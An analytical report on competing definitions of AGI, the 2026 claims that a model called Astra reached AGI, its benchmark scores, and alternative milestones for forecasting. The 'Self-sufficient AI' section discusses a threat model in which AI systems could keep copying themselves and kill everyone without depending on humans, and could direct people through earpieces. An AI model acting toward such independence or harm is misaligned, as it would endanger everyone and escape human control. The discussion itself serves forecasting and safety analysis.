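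Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI. OpenAI had an interest in an early date, which would free it from Microsoft's rights, while Microsoft had an interest in a late one. The wording of the definition also shifts easily. Fortune's paraphrase refers to "cognitive tasks" done as well as or better than a human does them, so unlike OpenAI's charter it leaves out physical work and includes systems that only match humans.

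In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel had verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and cover models made after AGI, so Microsoft had less to lose from a declaration of AGI than before.

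The announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel, which test it would apply or how long it could take. The panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, and the published terms gave nobody else a way to start the process if OpenAI preferred to keep the arrangement.

In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process had not changed. Two months later, after seven years of tying their agreement to AGI, they switched to fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder also reported that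 it was gone.

### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said a few months later that AGI had more or less arrived, no payment to Microsoft depended on it. He told the news conference for Astra's launch on 3 September that people would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In an interview he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He also wrote that the world was entering the AGI era, whether one thought the decisive model was this one, the last or the next. OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

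Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived, and mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. He had made the same claim in March, before Astra existed, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026). That time he defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. In 2024 he had suggested a different criterion, passing nearly every exam that people take, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?") (吴, 2026).

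Huang gave no definition in September. His claim was at best unproven by his own test from March, because nobody had yet built such a company with Astra. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that it might be possible in theory but remained "a hypothetical". Marcus called Huang's announcement an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Huang profits if people believe that more Nvidia chips produce AGI, which is a good reason to want evidence from him but does not make him wrong.

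### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded by collecting the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 and comparing them with what was known about Astra. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) begins by noting that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

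The results published for Astra cover a wide range of work on a computer.

| Test | What it involves | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2% |
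| AutomationBench | Automating workflows with many steps | 41.4% |

None of these tests has a pass mark for AGI, so the scores alone cannot show whether Astra passed or failed. The scores also can't be ranked against each other without human scores. Most people could not solve any FrontierMath problem, while an experienced office worker might do very well on AutomationBench or find it as hard as Astra did.

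吴 attributes the gap between 97.6% and 41.4% to how clearly the tasks are defined. In 吴's view, Astra matches or beats people when the rules are clear and the answer can be checked, but often fails when a process is long and its goal is unclear. That fits the experience of testers who give models incomplete instructions. But Astra scored only 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which also consists of precise questions with known answers, so difficulty and length must explain part of the pattern too.

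Nobody had tested Astra against many of the older proposals. The AGI Society could offer evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. Its list also includes the Coffee Test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar house. None of Astra's published results involves physical work, so they have no bearing on that test.

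Astra falls well short of the eight tasks that Marcus and Brundage require. It has not been scored on Nilsson's employment test, but it completed about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which suggests it would not pass. Of the proposals with a definite threshold, Astra comes closest to passing ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize itself does not accept that test as proof of AGI.

Another problem is deciding which system deserves the credit. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. The AGI Society points out that Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems did together. The internal model's work could count under OpenAI's charter, which refers to "systems", but Metaculus' requirement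 of a single unified system would exclude it.

### Arguments over the claim

People who think AGI has arrived usually apply a modest standard. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consulting firm Forrester describes four stages of AGI and places Astra at the first, "competent". Its main evidence is that ARC-AGI-3 went from unsolvable to solved in six months. Forrester also objects that several of the Marcus and Brundage tasks describe superintelligence, which is fair, since the list includes Nobel-caliber discoveries.

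Forrester's own standard has the opposite fault of being very low. What it calls a competent AGI works "within a specific domain under close supervision" and identifies gaps in its knowledge but cannot reliably fill them. A system that needs close supervision is not "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's charter requires, and one that works within a specific domain is hardly general. Forrester wrote this description as a forecast before Astra's release, so it did not lower the standard to fit the model.

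A better argument for the claim concerns autonomy. Business Standard judges that Astra comes closer to the charter's "highly autonomous" than any earlier OpenAI model, because it can fill out forms, build websites and troubleshoot software largely on its own. On OSWorld 2.0 it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. This is progress on one part of the definition. The definition also requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and the scores on AutomationBench and the Remote Labor Index count against the claim that Astra does so.

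Brockman's claim about an era is easier to defend than Huang's, since he allowed that the decisive model might be the previous one or the next. 吴 reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find the turning point afterwards. If he is right, nobody can date AGI more precisely than to within a few models. But Brockman named no test that any of the three models would have to pass, so his claim is almost impossible to refute.

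Critics mostly object to drawing a general conclusion from particular scores. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only adaptability and the ability to reason about new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test of something general. The researcher Rebecca Johnson said in the same article that the hype moves "far too quickly" from tests to talk of new eras. If no single test can establish AGI, a poor result on one, such as AutomationBench, also cannot rule it out unless the definition requires success at that kind of work.

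Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" by the standard of a well-educated adult. He had asked a model to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he supervised it for three hours. The model was GPT-5.6, so the anecdote is weak evidence about Astra.

Halperin also proposes the real interest rate, the return on safe government bonds after inflation, as a sign of AGI that needs no panel of judges. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to real rates. If investors believed that AI would soon bring growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending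 on data centers, but Astra's release added little. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields have on average fallen by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

Interest rates are public and hard for a company to influence with its claims, so they are better evidence of whether a criterion has been met than a chief executive's word. But they reflect how investors expect AI to affect the economy. If investors expect employers to take a long time to adopt a system, they have no reason to push rates up when it is released, however capable it is.

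## Whether a single threshold is worth testing for

The argument over Astra was hard to settle partly because each side could pick the criterion that suited it. Some researchers have concluded that the field should stop asking whether AGI has arrived. Others would replace the threshold with a better one or with several, and some think the term "AGI" is useful despite being vague.

### Dropping AGI as a goal

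Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper for the researchers who decide what the field works on. They describe six "traps" that lead to badly chosen goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- People use one word for different goals, so they assume that they agree and never debate the goals themselves.
- Vague concepts lead to weak experiments, because an experimenter can decide afterwards which claim a result supports.
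- Researchers present a goal as purely technical when it depends on social or ethical judgments. Universal intelligence is one of the paper's examples.
- Money, fashion or luck decides which goals people pursue. The paper's examples include OpenAI's emphasis on economic value and the race for top benchmark scores.
- Developers call a system general and put off deciding what it is for. The work they avoid piles up, as it does when programmers postpone cleaning up their code.
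- The people who set the goals leave out other academic disciplines and the communities that the technology affects.

Putting off the decision about purpose makes testing harder. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but nobody can say what those are for a system that its developers advertise as able to act in any environment.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the one general goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider group of people. They concede that careful work on defining AGI, such as "Levels of AGI", may avoid some of the traps, but argue that people mostly want AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the word has cultural associations that no definition can remove, so anyone seeking money or power can use it to evoke a utopia or a catastrophe.

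The traps are real, but the paper gives less evidence that the word "AGI" causes them. Researchers also chase benchmark scores in narrow fields, and would probably continue if everyone dropped the term. For anyone who still wants an overarching goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, though researchers do have established ways to study whether a particular tool helps its users.

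The paper is also about which goals to pursue, but people can forecast an event without making it a goal. A forecaster can still follow the paper's advice to be specific by replacing one question about AGI with several about particular tasks and explaining why those tasks matter.

### A cloud seen from inside

Toner has a narrower complaint. She thinks the term AGI stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way no earlier system had been. She compares AGI to a cloud that looks like a single object from far away but is spread over a wide area up close. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. She imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing, when one means OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another means AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a conscious machine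 that works exactly like a brain.

In her experience, people use "AGI" either to predict that the world will change once AI reaches some point, or to say that AI still has a long way to go. In the first case, she would name the point and explain why it would change the world. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself at a runaway pace should talk about fully automated AI research, and someone who expects permanent mass unemployment should talk about AI that adapts as well as people do. In the second case, she would say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or "superintelligence".

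Toner acknowledges that "superintelligence" is also a vague term, but thinks it is still far enough from current systems to be useful as a general direction. One of her readers replied that misleading definitions of it were already appearing. If the shortest current forecasts are right, the word may be useful for only another year or two. Her advice to start from the consequence will stay useful for longer. A forecaster who follows it decides what change to warn about, then works back to the capability that would cause it.

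### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including Yann LeCun, keep a single target but choose a different one in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026).

Goldfeder and colleagues begin by denying that humans are general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking over rough ground, so walking feels easy to us even though it is hard for robots. Chess feels hard to us, but a programmer can easily build a machine that beats any human player. They therefore argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

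Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected to this view in December 2025, saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. This is a good reply, because Levin's universal search can also solve any problem with checkable solutions given enough time, and that doesn't make it a general intelligence in any useful sense.

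They also reject definitions of AGI that use humans as the standard, calling them inconsistent because human abilities are not general. This is less convincing, because someone who says that AGI means "general in roughly the way humans are" is using "general" loosely but not contradicting themselves.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which could learn to outperform people at anything people do and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's position, except that they don't want to compare machines with a human baseline. They expect specialized systems to do best, because a system with limited resources does worse on each task when it also has to cover others. For example, they doubt that one AI could both predict how proteins fold and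 fold laundry as well as two specialized systems could.

That expectation conflicts somewhat with the emphasis on fast learning. Language models learn some new tasks from very little data because their developers first trained them on text about almost everything. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend broad training on unlabeled data to acquire generic knowledge, so breadth may be what lets a system specialize quickly.

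SAI also faces the difficulty of choosing tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks beyond human ability to those with "utility", but say they have not defined utility and leave the question to others. They consider it largely separate from their argument, but calculating a speed of learning requires deciding what the system has to learn and how much each task counts. Suppose two systems start to outperform human experts after the following hours of practice.

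| System | Reading medical scans | Negotiating contracts | Plain average | Average if scans count nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100 | 51 | 11.8 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

System B learns faster if the two tasks are equally important, and system A learns faster if scans matter much more. Majumdar's result that generality depends on the distribution of tasks therefore also applies to SAI.

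The definition also sets no time limit, so no test could show that a system is not SAI, just as no test can refute a claim about learning in the limit. A forecaster would have to add the missing terms, for example by asking whether by the end of 2028 any system will outperform experts on 15 of 20 new tasks after at most 100 hours of practice on each, with a named panel choosing the tasks that year. One advantage over a fixed list of skills is that developers cannot prepare for tasks that nobody has chosen yet.

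### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's proposed milestone is AI systems that could keep copying themselves if every human died. That is the earliest point at which AI could kill everyone and still survive.

The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If AI systems could run power plants but humans still ran them, the AI population might not qualify. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work no more than a couple of years after it becomes possible, and anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about what will happen rather than about what a word means.

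Cotra and Lee disagree in this way in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Cotra puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than half. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, puts it at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years. Lee doubts that robots will soon have hands as good as ours or run for years without expensive repairs. He also points to the unwritten knowledge of workers in Taiwanese chip factories. Cotra thinks that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that AI systems could learn the factory work by training on it or by trial and error.

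They also discussed a weaker milestone, in which an AI population directs a small number of unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggested a thousand people. Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thought it would take tens of millions of people, because mines, forests and telephone poles are spread around the world.

The definition is clear enough to show these differences, but nobody can test it directly, because that would require everyone to die. Cotra expects a period in which humans still do scattered jobs and nobody knows how replaceable they are. A forecast about self-sufficiency therefore also needs observable signs, such as a chip factory that runs for a month with no staff.

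### Automated AI research

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that when powerful AI seems only a few years away, changing the definition can double or triple a median forecast. She had defined full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, a figure she calls arbitrary. She now distinguishes three milestones. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can make any progress at all without people, "parity" when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed up the work.

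The invented figures below show how an AI company might pass them. Its rate of progress with both humans and AI is always 100.

| Rate with AI alone | Rate with humans alone | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | None |
| 5 | 45 | Adequacy |
| 50 | 30 | Parity |
| 80 | 15 | Cotra's 25% rule |
| 105 | 10 | Supremacy |

Cotra guessed that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The same person could therefore answer "When will AI research be automated?" with two years or five, depending on which threshold is meant.

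The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses similar milestones in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). It defines a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) as a system that would do as well as a company's human researchers would if each were as skilled as the best one. The comparison concerns "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The system may use 1% of the company's compute for this, and must also be able to do all the company's coding with 5%. A later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources.

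These numbers are much more precise than "most economically valuable work", but the events are still hypothetical. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to a simpler milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. No company faces that choice, so people who disagree about whether the milestone has passed have no event to check. The reply acknowledged the weakness and said that the alternatives all seemed worse. Another reader proposed comparing a company's AI spending with its payroll, figures that an accountant could look up.

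Precise wording also leaves open which measurements would show that a system qualifies. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below a set level. Two members of the project disagreed about how long these tasks would have to be, at an 80% success rate, for a system to count as an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was one year and Eli Lifland's was 125 years. Switching from one figure to the other moved the forecast from October 2028 to December 2029.

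The definition of a milestone can also change while its name stays the same. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* required a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to be faster than the best human researcher and cheap enough to run in large numbers. By December, the project had dropped a requirement that a SAR match 30 times as many of the best researchers, each working 30 times as fast. A SAR forecast from early 2025 is therefore for a harder target than one from 2026, and a forecaster who cites either should quote the definition.

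When the definition stays fixed, changes in the forecast show how the evidence has changed. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months before the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributed a larger change in November mainly to a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In August, even the project's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

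All the forecasters in the group now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Their methods give dates for a SAR from February 2027 to mid-2028. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Since Zvi and the group all mean roughly the same thing by a SAR, readers can compare their forecasts, which they could not do with three dates for "AGI".

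The project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and colleagues also call for companies to pause or slow down. If companies did so and no SAR arrived in 2027, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. Forecasters should specify how large a slowdown would make such a forecast no longer apply.

### The case for keeping the word

The AI Futures Project, which defines these milestones, says it has basically abandoned the term "AGI" but still uses it loosely, in headings for example, to refer to the whole group.

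Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends the term "AGI" by comparing AGI to a region that someone is driving to. The region's name is enough for most of the trip, and its borders look vague only on arrival. Someone driving from Texas to the Midwest can set off without deciding whether Missouri is part of the Midwest.

*Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, argues that the term has lost its meaning, much as "Let's go to New York!" is a clear plan from a distance but no help to someone standing in Times Square. The post infers from all the disagreement about AGI that it must be very close. The inference is weak, because Gubrud in 1997 and Goertzel and Pennachin in 2007 gave different definitions of AGI when no system was close to meeting either.

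Irving's comparison works as long as the region is small compared with the distance left to drive. A three-year gap between two definitions of AGI hardly matters to someone who expects AGI in 30 years, but it doubles the forecast of someone who expects it in three. The gaps are now often wider than that. Chen and colleagues think AGI is already here, while Lee's median for self-sufficient AI is half a century away. The term "AGI" is therefore precise enough for a claim that AI will transform the world this century, but not for a forecast about 2028.

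A broad word can also separate general systems from narrow ones, whatever the date. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person but cannot draft a letter, while a language model can attempt both and many other things that its developers never listed. The distinction still matters for safety testing, because testers can list a narrow system's uses in advance but not a general system's. Toner could reply that ChatGPT was already general in this sense in 2022, so the arrival of a general system cannot be the event that a forecast predicts. Generality can still be one of the conditions, as it is in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, alongside the ten tasks and the deadline.
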